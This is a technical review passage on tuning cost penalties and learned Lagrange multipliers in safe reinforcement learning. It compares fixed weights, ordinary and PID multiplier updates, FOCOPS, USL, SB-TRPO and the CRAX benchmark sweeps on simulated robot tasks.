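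Sohrabi and colleagues later found the same widening effect outside reinforcement learning. They trained a simple classifier to separate two kinds of iris flower with a margin around the dividing line, a problem whose best multipliers are known. None of the methods they compared reached those multipliers unless K_P was at least 1, and higher values of K_P allowed a broader range of K_I. In another task, which limited how many connections a network could use, raising K_P steadily reduced the overshoot until the network stopped short of the limit. Because the effect is steady, a designer can find a suitable K_P by repeatedly halving the interval between a value that is too low and one that is too high, which takes far fewer trials than a full sweep.

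The main drawback of a proportional term is that it passes noise in the measured cost straight into the multiplier. When they trained a classifier to treat ten demographic groups equally, the multipliers were unstable without smoothing, especially at higher K_P. With a smoothing coefficient of 0.99, the method reduced violations faster than the ordinary rule and reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for the ordinary rule. Adding K_P therefore made K_I easier to choose but introduced the smoothing coefficient as another setting. Safe reinforcement learning has the same problem with noise because it estimates cost from a limited number of episodes.

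### An outside test that found little difference

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) compares the PID rule with the ordinary one while testing a new method, which shows the agent how much of its cost allowance remains. Once the allowance is gone, the method replaces the task reward with a fixed penalty, so that every episode stays within the limit and not just the average. The paper uses K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.1 for the PID rule, lists no derivative gain, and runs five seeds. The ordinary multiplier, used in TRPO-Lagrangian, has a learning rate of 0.03 in the first task below and 0.05 in the other two.

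The tasks were Reacher, in which a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region, and simplified Safety Gym tasks for the Point and Car robots, in which the hazard stays in one place. The table gives the cost per episode over training, with the unconstrained TRPO agent for comparison.

| Task | Agent | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | unconstrained | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 |
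| Reacher | ordinary multiplier | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 |
| Reacher | PID | 5.68 | 10.02 | 10.94 |
| Point Goal | unconstrained | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| Point Goal | ordinary multiplier | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Point Goal | PID | 18.24 | 52.00 | 59.78 |
| Car Goal | unconstrained | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 |
| Car Goal | ordinary multiplier | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |
| Car Goal | PID | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 |

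Mean cost was 5% to 18% lower with PID, but its worst episodes in the two Safety Gym tasks had higher costs. Task performance differed by at most about 2%. Sootla and colleagues report no significant difference between the two methods "even after significant tuning efforts", though they say PID made training somewhat more stable.

The result casts doubt on the claim that hand-tuning is easy, since a second team put in real effort and gained little. It is a weaker test of the rule itself than it appears, because Sootla and colleagues set the Safety Gym limits at about the average cost of the unconstrained agent. In Point Goal, the limit was 20 and the unconstrained agent averaged 16, so an agent could ignore safety and still comply. The multiplier then falls towards zero under either rule, which leaves the two rules little chance to differ.

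In Reacher, the cost limit was 10 and the unconstrained agent averaged 18, so the multiplier had to reduce the cost. The PID agent's 99th-percentile cost was only slightly above the limit, while the ordinary agent's was almost 50% above it. This is the kind of improvement Stooke and colleagues had claimed, but Sootla and colleagues also report that none of the multiplier methods converged on Reacher. The percentiles also come from individual episodes, while both rules are designed to control only the average cost.

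### Two more gains to choose

Together, these studies support the claim that a proportional term widens the range of workable multiplier learning rates, but the PID method adds two gains, K_P and K_D. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the proportional term provides damping and the derivative term anticipates violations. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the method reduces oscillation but adds hyperparameters to tune.

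How easy the new gains are to set seems to depend on the task. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, ran the most thorough independent sweep, on a simulated robot that had to move in a circle under three limits: a boundary, a maximum speed and a minimum speed. They tried two values of K_P, five of K_I from 0.0001 to 1 and three of K_D, for a total of 30 combinations with five seeds each. Only a narrow range around K_I = 0.001 kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. They suggest that the robustness seen with a single limit weakens when several limits act on the same policy.

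Two details make that finding less certain. Each of their curves averages over all values of the other two gains, so a K_I that works well with one K_P and badly with the other would look mediocre. Their printed update rule also adds the three terms to the old λ instead of computing λ afresh, which would sum the violations twice and encourage oscillation. They say they used existing code for the comparison methods, so the error may be only in the paper and not in the code.

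*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a disturbance-rejection controller as a successor to PID. The paper varies the derivative gain on two Safety Gym tasks for the Car robot.

| K_D | Average cost, CarPush | Average cost, CarButton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.28 | 114.33 |
| 0.1 | 46.81 | 68.29 |
| 0.01 | 34.67 | 89.72 |
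| 0.001 | 121.45 | not reported |

They conclude that PID is highly sensitive to K_D. The results do vary a great deal, but the rule doesn't explain why. Lowering K_D from 0.01 to 0.001 only shrinks a term that was already small, and Stooke and colleagues had obtained good results with no derivative term, yet the cost in CarPush more than tripled. Average reward was also close to zero or negative throughout, so these agents had barely learned their tasks. Some of the variation may therefore come from training that failed for other reasons.

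In the same study, PID had a lower average cost than the ordinary rule in four of six comparisons, which covered three car tasks with two learning algorithms each. PID reduced the cost from 61.5 to 26.2 in one comparison and raised it from 25.9 to 34.7 in another. Zhang and colleagues were testing PID as a competitor and had no reason to tune it for each task, but a designer who copies published gains is in much the same position. Spoor and colleagues compared the two rules on a wider set of eight tasks.

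The integral term can also cause problems. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) reports that this running sum usually grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the untrained agent is very unsafe. The paper replaces the sum with a moving average, controlled by an additional weight. A moving average shrinks to zero when the cost stays at the limit, so it can't supply the lasting penalty that the sum provides. An agent that needs this penalty would settle somewhat above the limit.

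Designers who still want to use the method can follow the search order that Sohrabi and colleagues suggest for the version without a derivative term. The search starts with a K_P large enough to have a clear effect, then moves to a grid of K_I values around a learning rate that suits the ordinary rule. Smoothing can stay off if the cost measurements are free of noise, but this is rare in reinforcement learning.

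## Eight robot tasks swept over 25 safety weights

Most tests of learned multipliers leave out the fixed safety weight that the multiplier replaces, so they don't show what a careful search for a good weight would have achieved. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed weights on each of eight robot tasks, picked the weight that should meet a given cost limit, and compared it with the ordinary multiplier update and the PID update. The March 2026 revision of the study covers eight tasks at two limits each, up from four tasks at one limit in the first version, from October 2025.

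### The tasks and the sweep

All eight tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four are navigation tasks for the Point robot. Goal, Button and Push resemble the Safety Gym tasks of the same names. In Circle, the robot earns reward for moving along a circle and incurs cost when it crosses walls that cut off part of the circle. In the other four, a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged walker, two-legged half-cheetah or four-legged ant runs forward as fast as it can.

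In the running tasks, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, an agent incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold. The designers set this threshold at half the top speed of a PPO agent trained without constraints. A hopper episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, according to Gymnasium's *Hopper*, so a cost limit of 25 allows speeding in 2.5% of a full episode and a limit of 400 allows it in 40%. The designers later raised the hopper's threshold from 0.37 to 0.74, so a limit of 25 was stricter in the older version of the task.

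The 25 weights ran from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the one before. For each weight, Spoor and colleagues trained ten PPO agents with different seeds for 35 million steps and averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. They rescaled the cost gradient in every run, so the size of a task's rewards should not affect which weight the task needs.

### What the sweep cost

The sweep took 8 × 25 × 10 = 2,000 runs. The comparison of three methods at two limits took another 8 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 480, for a total of 2,480. Each run used about 23 core-hours (23 hours on one processor core). Mapping the effect of one weight in one task therefore took 250 runs and about 5,750 core-hours, or nearly four days on a 64-core server. The whole study used about 57,000 core-hours.

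A designer with only one cost limit to meet would not need the full sweep. Average cost fell steadily as the weight rose in all eight tasks, so a binary search would find the best of the 25 weights in about five trials. With ten seeds per trial, that is 50 runs and 1,150 core-hours. A learned multiplier with ten seeds takes 230 core-hours if its own settings need no search. Unlike a single learned multiplier, the full sweep gives an estimate of the right weight for every limit in its range. Anyone who uses the same task, algorithm and rescaling can start from the published curves.

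### Frontiers of three shapes

Plotting return against cost for all 25 weights gives a measured return-cost frontier. Its slope is the extra return that one more unit of allowed cost buys. In the example of two routes to a goal, the slope is 0.75, the same as the weight at which the agent switches routes. Where the slope is steep, tightening the limit a little costs the agent a lot of return. Spoor and colleagues describe three patterns:

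| Task | Shape of the frontier |
|---|---|
| Circle | steep below a cost of about 20, nearly flat above it |
| Button | about the same slope throughout |
| Hopper | steep below about 25, flatter from 25 to 300, steep again above 300 |

In Circle, the natural limit is near the bend at 20, because a tighter limit gives up a lot of return and a looser one gains little. Button has no such point, so the designer has to decide directly how much return a unit of cost is worth.

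In Hopper, an agent trained with the ordinary multiplier update achieved a return of 1,683 at a cost limit of 25. Raising the limit to 400 increased its cost from about 25 to 358 but left its return unchanged.

That flat stretch cannot be part of the best achievable frontier, because an agent can always mix two policies. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page for the software library that Spoor and colleagues used, lists an unconstrained PPO agent in the same task with a return of 2,337 and a cost of 550. An agent that used that policy in 63% of its episodes and the low-cost policy in the rest would also have an average cost of about 358, but its return would be about 2,100. With mixing, the frontier cannot get steeper as cost rises. The measured curve therefore shows what PPO found in training, and a better algorithm could move it.

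The slopes are in raw units of return and cost, so they are hard to compare between tasks. Spoor and colleagues found steeper slopes in the running tasks than in navigation and attribute this to scale, since returns reach the thousands in the running tasks but stay in the tens in navigation. They warn that a steep slope does not mean a task is harder to learn.

### The weight that meets a limit

To find the right weight for a cost limit, Spoor and colleagues smoothed the curve of cost against weight and took the weight where the curve crossed the limit. The second limit was 10 in the navigation tasks and 400 in the running tasks.

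| Task | Weight for a limit of 25 | Weight for the second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| Half-cheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

At the same limit of 25, Button needs almost six times the weight that Push does. Going by these curves, using λ = 1 everywhere would exceed the limit in six of the eight tasks. A weight of 4.33 would be enough to keep all eight within the limit, but it is more than five times what Circle and Push need.

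No simple correction converts the weight for one limit into the weight for another. Circle and Push need nearly the same weight at a limit of 25, but lowering the limit to 10 raises Circle's weight by a third and triples Push's. Relaxing the limit to 400 roughly halves the weight in three of the running tasks and divides it by 16 in Hopper. The Hopper weight of 0.07 is below the lowest weight in the sweep, so it was not tested in training.

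Reward units do not explain these differences, because the rescaling had already accounted for them. The rescaling seems to have worked well, since returns in Walker are more than 100 times those in Goal, yet their weights at a limit of 25 differ only by a factor of two. The running tasks also have similar weights, between 1.11 and 1.70 at the same limit. They share a definition of cost, and each task's threshold depends on how fast its robot can run. At that limit, a weight tuned on one running task would have been a fair first guess for the others, which was not true of the navigation tasks.

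In theory, the rescaled gradients should cancel at λ = 1 whatever the limit, as Stooke and colleagues had argued. Noise is a plausible explanation for weights as high as 7.95. An algorithm estimates each gradient from a limited batch of experience, and random error makes the estimate longer than the true gradient. If the cost gradient is noisier than the return gradient, which is likely when unsafe events are rare, the rescaling makes the penalty too weak and a larger λ is needed to compensate. The right weight would then vary with the amount of noise, which would depend on the task and on how rare unsafe events have become. Nobody has tested this explanation on these tasks.

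### Fixed and learned weights compared

For each task and limit, Spoor and colleagues trained ten agents with the chosen fixed weight, ten with the ordinary update and ten with the PID update. They ruled out any method whose average cost was above the limit and ranked the rest by return. The ordinary update ranked first in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining one, Goal at a limit of 25, no method stayed within the limit.

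The table gives average return, then average cost with its standard deviation, for the running tasks.

| Task and limit | Fixed weight | Ordinary update | PID update | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292; 6.3 ± 6.3 | 1,683; 24.5 ± 6.2 | 1,444; 26.6 ± 15.7 | ordinary |
| Walker, 25 | 2,669; 3.0 ± 3.8 | 3,128; 22.6 ± 5.6 | 3,132; 29.8 ± 12.7 | ordinary |
| Half-cheetah, 25 | 2,862; 4.8 ± 3.0 | 2,746; 22.3 ± 15.1 | 2,965; 16.8 ± 28.3 | PID |
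| Ant, 25 | −2,602; 0.5 ± 1.0 | 3,387; 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332; 18.6 ± 7.6 | PID |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980; 429 ± 199 | 1,683; 358 ± 35 | 1,713; 347 ± 45 | PID |
| Walker, 400 | 4,334; 410 ± 319 | 3,400; 382 ± 59 | 4,089; 418 ± 25 | ordinary |
| Half-cheetah, 400 | 4,089; 284 ± 428 | 2,940; 315 ± 191 | 3,366; 387 ± 62 | fixed |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023; 506 ± 296 | 2,727; 323 ± 163 | 2,204; 377 ± 132 | ordinary |

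The best method depended on the limit in three of these four tasks. For the ant, PID did best at a limit of 25 and the ordinary update did best at 400, so a researcher who tested only one of these limits would recommend a method that did worse at the other.

Some of these wins depend on small differences in cost. In Walker at a limit of 400, PID earned 20% more return than the ordinary update but lost because its average cost was 4% over the limit. If costs up to 10% over the limit were allowed, the fixed weight would win in Hopper and Walker at 400 as well as in Half-cheetah. The count of seven, six and two is therefore good evidence that no method dominates, but weak evidence that the ordinary update is slightly better than PID.

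How well the agents learned also affected the results, independently of the limit. With both automatic updates, the ant earned less return at a limit of 400 than at 25. Any agent that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so the looser limit cannot have reduced the best achievable return, and these agents must have learned less well. Poor learning may also explain the results on Goal, where all three methods missed the limit of 25 even though at least one met the limit of 10.

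### Why the fixed weight missed its target

At a cost limit of 25, the chosen fixed weight led to costs between 0.5 and 6.3 in all four running tasks. In Circle it led to a cost of 4.75. These agents were too cautious, and the ant with a fixed weight had a negative average return. Spoor and colleagues point out that such agents still come close to the measured frontier, so they trade return for cost efficiently, but not at the point the designer asked for.

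The smoothing may have caused much of this. If five neighbouring weights give costs of 320, 80, 20, 5 and 1, the measured cost drops below 25 just before the third weight. Replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours changes the middle three to 140, 35 and about 9. The smoothed curve then reaches 25 only between the third and fourth weights, where the real cost is about 14. Smoothing raises a curve that falls steeply and then levels off, so the chosen weight is too high.

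The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to fixed weights at the tighter limits. In Hopper and Walker, the automatic updates do better partly because they use the whole cost allowance of 25, which a slightly lower fixed weight might also have done. In practice, a designer who saw a cost of 3 would try again with a lower weight. That would take another 230 core-hours for ten seeds, whereas a learned multiplier makes the correction during the run.

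### How much single runs vary

Agents with the same settings often ended up with very different costs. In Half-cheetah at a limit of 400, the winning fixed weight had an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. Ten runs would give roughly those figures if seven hardly ever broke the speed threshold and three broke it in about 950 of every 1,000 steps. No single agent would then have a cost near 284. The two-route example behaves the same way at its switching weight.

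At the limit of 400, both automatic updates had a smaller spread of costs than the fixed weight in all four running tasks, often by a factor of three or more. The multiplier adjusts to each run separately, which moves an agent's cost towards the limit whether it is too high or too low. Because this result is consistent across the tasks, it is better evidence for learned multipliers than the count of wins.

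Whether the PID or the ordinary automatic update was steadier depended on the limit. PID had the smaller spread in three of the four running tasks at a limit of 400, but the larger spread in all four at 25. The documentation in OmniSafe's PID code describes PID as more stable than the ordinary update, but that was true for only some of these results.

A method that meets a limit on average can still produce many agents that exceed it. If the costs of runs follow a bell curve, about a third of the Walker agents trained with the ordinary update would exceed the limit of 25, and almost half of the Hopper agents would. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. With the same spread, the Walker agents' average cost would have to be about 16 for about 95% of them to stay below 25.

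But a stricter limit does not always make an agent safer. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested a multiplier method on a simulated racing task at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and the violation grew as the limit tightened. Part of that increase may be arithmetic, since an agent whose cost does not respond to the limit exceeds 15 by more than it exceeds 25. The test used one seed and a million steps per run, far less training than in the sweep. *SafeDreamer* (2023) also describes poor results for multiplier methods at low limits and attributes them to errors in the network that predicts future cost, and such errors prevent any weight from controlling the agent precisely.

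### One set of PID gains

The PID results come from a single configuration, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge this and describe it as the most common practical choice. With no derivative term, the method is a PI controller. The proportional gain was at most a thousandth of the values Stooke and colleagues used, which were between 0.1 and 1. When the cost is 20 over the limit, this gain adds only 0.002 to λ, so in navigation the proportional term, which is supposed to prevent oscillation, was almost absent.

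The integral term was also slow. In Goal at a limit of 10, PID ended with a cost of about 27, and the library's code suggests why. The integral term starts at the multiplier's initial value, here 1.0, and the sweep put the right weight at 4.67, so λ had to rise by 3.67. With one update per 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, and each unit of average excess cost raises λ by 1,750 × 0.0001 = 0.175 over the whole run. For λ to reach 4.67 by the end, the agent's cost would have to average 21 over the limit across the whole run. The final cost of 27 is consistent with λ still rising, or having only just reached 4.67, when training stopped.

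The ordinary update had a learning rate of 0.035, or 350 times K_I, so it did not have this problem. In navigation, the comparison was therefore mostly between a fast and a slow version of the same rule. The same gains made the controller responsive enough in the running tasks, where early costs can exceed the limit by several hundred and K_I then moves λ by several hundredths at each update.

These results suggest that a common default can fail without any obvious sign, because a multiplier that rises slowly and smoothly looks stable on a training curve. They provide little evidence about how well a tuned PID update could do.

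### What changed between the two versions

The first version, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, was more favourable to automatic updates. It covered the four navigation tasks at a limit of 25. The ordinary update matched the best fixed weight in Circle and Goal and did better in Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues concluded that automatic updates can match and sometimes exceed the performance of the best fixed weight, and they attributed the gains to training taking a different course when the weight changes.

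A likely mechanism is that the penalty increased gradually, as the AUP researchers deliberately arranged in SafeLife. The multiplier in the first version started at 0.001 and had to grow, while a fixed weight applies in full from the first step. The revision started λ at 1.0, above the right weight for Circle and Push at a limit of 25, which removed most of the early period of low penalty.

The search grids differed too. In the first version, Spoor and colleagues chose a separate range of weights for each task, up to 2 for Circle and up to 8 for Button, and did not list rescaled gradients among their settings. The revision used one grid for all eight tasks, including those with returns in the thousands. The first version also compared PID with the ordinary update partly on the best performance reached at any time during training, which makes a method that oscillates look better than its final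 average would. The main comparison in the revision uses performance at the end of training.

Both versions report that the right weight depends heavily on the task and that PID does not consistently beat the ordinary update. The revision drops the broad claim that automatic updates match or beat the best fixed weight. It concludes instead that the best method depends on the task and the limit, so a single point on the frontier is not enough to judge an algorithm.

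### Papers that test one limit

A cost limit of 25 has been a common choice since Safety Gym. OmniSafe's benchmark of 16 safe algorithms on 14 tasks used it throughout, as did the tests in OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*. But this limit is mild in some tasks and severe in others. It is 45% of the cost that OmniSafe's developers measured for unconstrained PPO in Goal, 16% in Button, under 5% in Hopper and under 3% in Ant. An average over such tasks combines results from very different levels of strictness, so an algorithm that does well under severe limits may look good or bad depending on how many running tasks, such as Hopper and Ant, the benchmark includes.

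Rankings can differ even at the same limit. The OmniSafe developers also tested the ordinary update and PID on the four running tasks at a limit of 25, training for 10 million steps. Every agent stayed within the limit on average. PID earned more return in Hopper, and the ordinary update earned more in the other three tasks. Spoor and colleagues found the reverse in Hopper, Half-cheetah and Ant. They trained for 35 million steps and rescaled the gradients, and the two groups may have used different gains, so neither result is wrong. A result showing one algorithm ahead of another at one limit and one training length supports that ranking only for that setup.

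Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits, chosen from both steep and flat parts of each frontier:

| Task | Limits in their comparison | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10, 25 | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 10, 25 | 15, 40 |
| Button | 10, 25 | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10, 25 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 25, 400 | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker, Half-cheetah, Ant | 25, 400 | 5, 400 |

Their own comparison covers only five of the 17 recommended combinations of task and limit: a limit of 10 in Push and 400 in each running task. In Button, both limits they tested were well below the recommended ones, so the study doesn't show which update works best under looser limits.

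The recommendations also rest on frontiers measured with PPO. In a preliminary test on Circle, Spoor and colleagues used five seeds to sweep 15 weights with soft actor-critic, which learns from stored past experience. Its frontier had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. A limit at the bend of one algorithm's frontier may be on a steep or flat part of another's, so researchers comparing several algorithms would need to measure more than one frontier before choosing limits.

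## Algorithms reported to be insensitive, and a 2026 benchmark that swept their settings

Several safe reinforcement learning algorithms are reportedly largely insensitive to their settings. If so, a designer can copy the published values and skip most of the search. For three of these algorithms, FOCOPS, USL and SB-TRPO, the evidence comes from the developers' own experiments. In June 2026, the CRAX benchmark added sweeps of the settings of five algorithms, including FOCOPS, run by a team that had invented none of them.

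### FOCOPS and its temperature

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, introduced FOCOPS, which updates the policy in two steps. It first works out the best new policy without asking whether the neural network can represent it, then trains the network to come as close to that policy as possible. The first step has a formula:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability · exp((A − ν · A_C) / λ)

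A is the action's advantage in return over the policy's average action, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. ν is the multiplier on cost, which the algorithm learns by the ordinary rule and keeps below a cap. λ is a temperature here, not a safety weight as the letter might suggest, and it sets how strongly differences between actions affect the policy.

Suppose the policy takes two actions equally often, and A − νA_C is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. At a temperature of λ = 1.5, the new policy takes the first action about twice as often as the second. The ratio is about 1.2 at λ = 5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1, so a lower temperature makes each update more abrupt. The temperature divides the return and cost terms alike, so it doesn't affect the trade-off between them, which ν sets.

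Zhang, Vuong and Ross tested ten temperatures on six simulated robots with speed limits, training for a million steps each time. They expressed return and cost as fractions of an unconstrained PPO agent's, and set the cost limit at half of that agent's cost.

| Temperature | Average return | Average cost (limit 0.50) | Return, walker | Return, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
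| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

They report that the other temperatures did 7.4% worse on average than the best one, 1.5. That average depends on the values they tested, and six of the ten lay between 1 and 3. At 0.1, average return was 27% lower and the walker's return was half as high. Cost stayed at the limit throughout, as the formula suggests it should, so on these tasks a badly chosen temperature slowed learning without making the agent unsafe.

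The cap on ν matters even less, provided it is high. Removing it reportedly lowered performance by 0.3%, or by about 1% when calculated from the paper's rounded results. But with a cap of 1, the penalty could not grow large enough to keep the half-cheetah and the swimmer within their limits, and both ended more than 20% over. That cap also gave the highest average return of all, so a search based only on return would have selected it.

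PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian were given the same search over caps, which makes the comparison fairer than most. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to the cap than FOCOPS was. Its average return was 0.66 with a cap of 1 and 0.55 with no cap.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross did not sweep the multiplier's learning rate, which was 0.01 for all three algorithms. For a second group of tasks, in which an ant or a humanoid runs in a circle, they lowered the temperature to 1.0, doubled the bound on how far an update may move the policy, and used batches about 24 times as large. They do not say whether the original values would have worked on these tasks, so the study gives no evidence that one configuration suits both groups.

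### USL and penalties that only need to be large enough

An ordinary safety weight can be too low or too high. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, use a penalty with only a lower bound. It charges the agent for the part of the cost above the limit and for nothing else:

maximise return − κ · max(0, cost − limit)

In the example of two routes to a goal, suppose the cost limit is 2 and the agent takes the short route in a share p of its episodes. Its expected return is 7 + 3p and its expected cost is 4p. Up to p = 0.5 it incurs no penalty, so taking the short route more often raises its score. Above that, raising p adds return at a rate of 3 and penalty at a rate of 4κ, so the score falls if κ is above 0.75. For any such κ, whether 1, 5 or 100, the best policy is therefore to take the short route in half of the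 episodes. No ordinary safety weight makes this policy the only best one.

Mathematicians call such a penalty exact. The penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one whenever κ is at least as large as the right multiplier, so the designer needs only an upper bound on the multiplier rather than its precise value.

The estimate still depends on the units of reward. If rewards were ten times larger, κ = 5 would no longer be enough in this example. A very large κ may also cause problems in practice. When training relies on noisy cost estimates, the penalty switches on and off as those estimates cross the limit, and a large κ makes the jumps larger.

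USL (Unrolling Safety Layer) applies the limit in every state, not just on average over an episode. From each state onward, the agent's expected discounted cost must not exceed 0.1. The lower bound on κ is then the largest multiplier in any state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this bound, and that the multiplier may be infinite in states where an accident is almost unavoidable. They used κ = 5 on all six of their tasks, which include a speed-limited ant, a robot arm pushing a cube and a car in traffic.

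Their sweeps of κ covered a speed-limit task and the driving task. When κ was too small, the cost sometimes failed to settle. When κ was large enough, the learning curves for different values were almost identical, as the theory predicts. They advise values above 5 but also recommend a grid search for better performance.

Some of this robustness may come from the other half of the algorithm, which corrects each action before the agent takes it and so can hide differences between policies trained with different values of κ. USL makes up to 20 small adjustments to the action, each of which lowers the predicted cost. On the speed-limited ant, agents trained with the penalty alone broke the limit in 5.1% of steps. Adding the correction reduced this to 0.6%, while with the correction alone the figure was 38.9%. The correction makes choosing an action five times slower, although the agent can still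 act 400 times a second.

Learned multipliers were sensitive in the same experiments. Raising the multiplier learning rate could make performance much worse, most of all in a method that uses a second neural network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. Zhang and colleagues advise keeping this rate far below the policy's learning rate. They used 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy.

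### SB-TRPO: a fraction in place of a weight

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) addresses tasks in which no unsafe event is acceptable, so the cost limit is zero. CPO tends to stall in this setting because it uses the whole update to reduce cost whenever the agent is over the limit. At each update, SB-TRPO instead estimates the largest cost reduction possible without moving too far from the old policy, and requires only a fraction β of that reduction. It uses any remaining freedom in the update to raise return.

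Suppose the best update for safety would lower cost by 2, and the best update for return would raise it by 1. With β = 0.75, the new policy has to lower cost by 1.5, so the algorithm mixes five parts of the safety update with one part of the return update. The designers call β the safety bias. It is a fraction with no units, so multiplying all rewards or all costs by ten leaves the mixture the same. This avoids the scale problem that affects safety weights and multiplier learning rates.

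Wagner and colleagues used β = 0.75 on all seven of their Safety-Gymnasium tasks, after what they describe as a light grid search between 0.6 and 0.9. They conclude that the algorithm is not overly sensitive to the choice. No value in that range led to collapse, but raising β steadily reduced return and increased safety, in a nearly linear trade-off. The designer therefore still has to decide how much return to give up for safety.

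A small change in β can improve results a lot. The table shows results for a variant of the algorithm that uses a learned estimate of each action's advantage. "Safe return" is the average return when episodes with any violation count as zero.

| Task | β | Safe return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 0.75 | 5.9 | 40% |
| Car Goal | 0.80 | 2.3 | 62% |
| Point Goal | 0.75 | 5.0 | 51% |
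| Point Goal | 0.80 | 1.7 | 69% |

The standard version, which does not use the learned estimate, reached 66% and 68% on these tasks at β = 0.75. A designer who switched versions without changing β would get a much less safe agent.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms, which they ran with the SafePO library's default settings except for a cost limit of 0. They tuned β on the tasks they reported but did not tune the other algorithms. The defaults may also not suit learned multipliers when the limit is zero. Cost cannot fall below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall, and an early overshoot is permanent. Wagner and colleagues point out that this makes performance highly sensitive to the multiplier's starting value, but they tested only the default, 0.001.

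They reran four of the algorithms with a limit of 15, including RCPO, which uses a learned multiplier, and C-TRPO, a relative of CPO.

| Algorithm and limit | Point Goal: safe return | Point Goal: episodes without a violation | Swimmer: episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 68% | 98% |
| RCPO, 0 | −0.01 | 85% | 67% |
| RCPO, 15 | 1.0 | 71% | 0% |
| C-TRPO, 0 | −2.2 | 88% | 97% |
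| C-TRPO, 15 | 1.2 | 66% | 1% |

Changing only the limit brought both algorithms close to SB-TRPO on Point Goal but removed nearly all of their safety on the swimmer. Wagner and colleagues take this as a reason not to tune the limit, and the swimmer results support them. The Point Goal results also suggest that much of SB-TRPO's lead there came from how the other algorithms were set up.

### The CRAX sweeps

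*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor. A run of 500 million steps can take as little as 13 minutes, which makes sweeps practical. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and the cost limit is usually 25.

The sweeps covered three tasks at the easiest level. In Point Goal, a small robot moves around hazards to reach a goal, and in Point Push, it moves around hazards to push a block into the goal. In Reacher Reach, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target without touching hazards. Tomilin and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time, left the rest at their base values, and trained three seeds for each setting.

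The first sweep varied settings not specific to safety: the policy learning rate, the entropy bonus, the discount factor, a setting for how far ahead the algorithm estimates an action's effect, and PPO's clip, which limits how much one update can change an action's probability. It covered PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version, P3O and FOCOPS, with 300 million steps per run. P3O uses the same kind of penalty as USL but raises κ while the agent is over the limit and lowers it otherwise.

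The second sweep varied each method's own safety settings over 500 million steps and added Sauté, which shows the agent its remaining cost allowance. Neither sweep included the benchmark's fixed-weight agent, which ran only with a safety weight of 1. CRAX's results therefore cannot show whether learned multipliers are less sensitive than the fixed weight they replace.

PPO-Lagrangian, PID and FOCOPS stayed close to the cost limit almost regardless of their settings. On Point Goal and Point Push, the only configuration to exceed the limit by more than 1.5 was PID with K_P = 1, which had a cost of 28.3 on Point Goal. The limit was harder to meet on the arm task, where PPO-Lagrangian reached a cost of 32.0 without an entropy bonus and PID reached 31.4 in one configuration. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit on that task.

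P3O was less reliable. Its cost on the arm task was between 26.9 and 49.8 in six of the 11 configurations in the first sweep, including the base one. P3O starts with a very small κ and adjusts it by about 10% at a time, so it gives up part of the advantage of an exact penalty, which depends on κ being large enough.

Sauté was the most sensitive. Its budget discount sets how much later costs count against the allowance. At 0.95, average costs ranged from 84 to 102 on the three tasks. At 0.999, they were between 0.2 and 11.4, but the agent's return was slightly negative on both Point tasks. Discounting probably explains the difference, because a violation 100 steps into an episode counts 0.6% as much as an immediate one at 0.95 and 90% as much at 0.999. At the base value of 0.99, the agent met the limit only on the arm task, where episodes last 200 steps rather than 1,000 or more.

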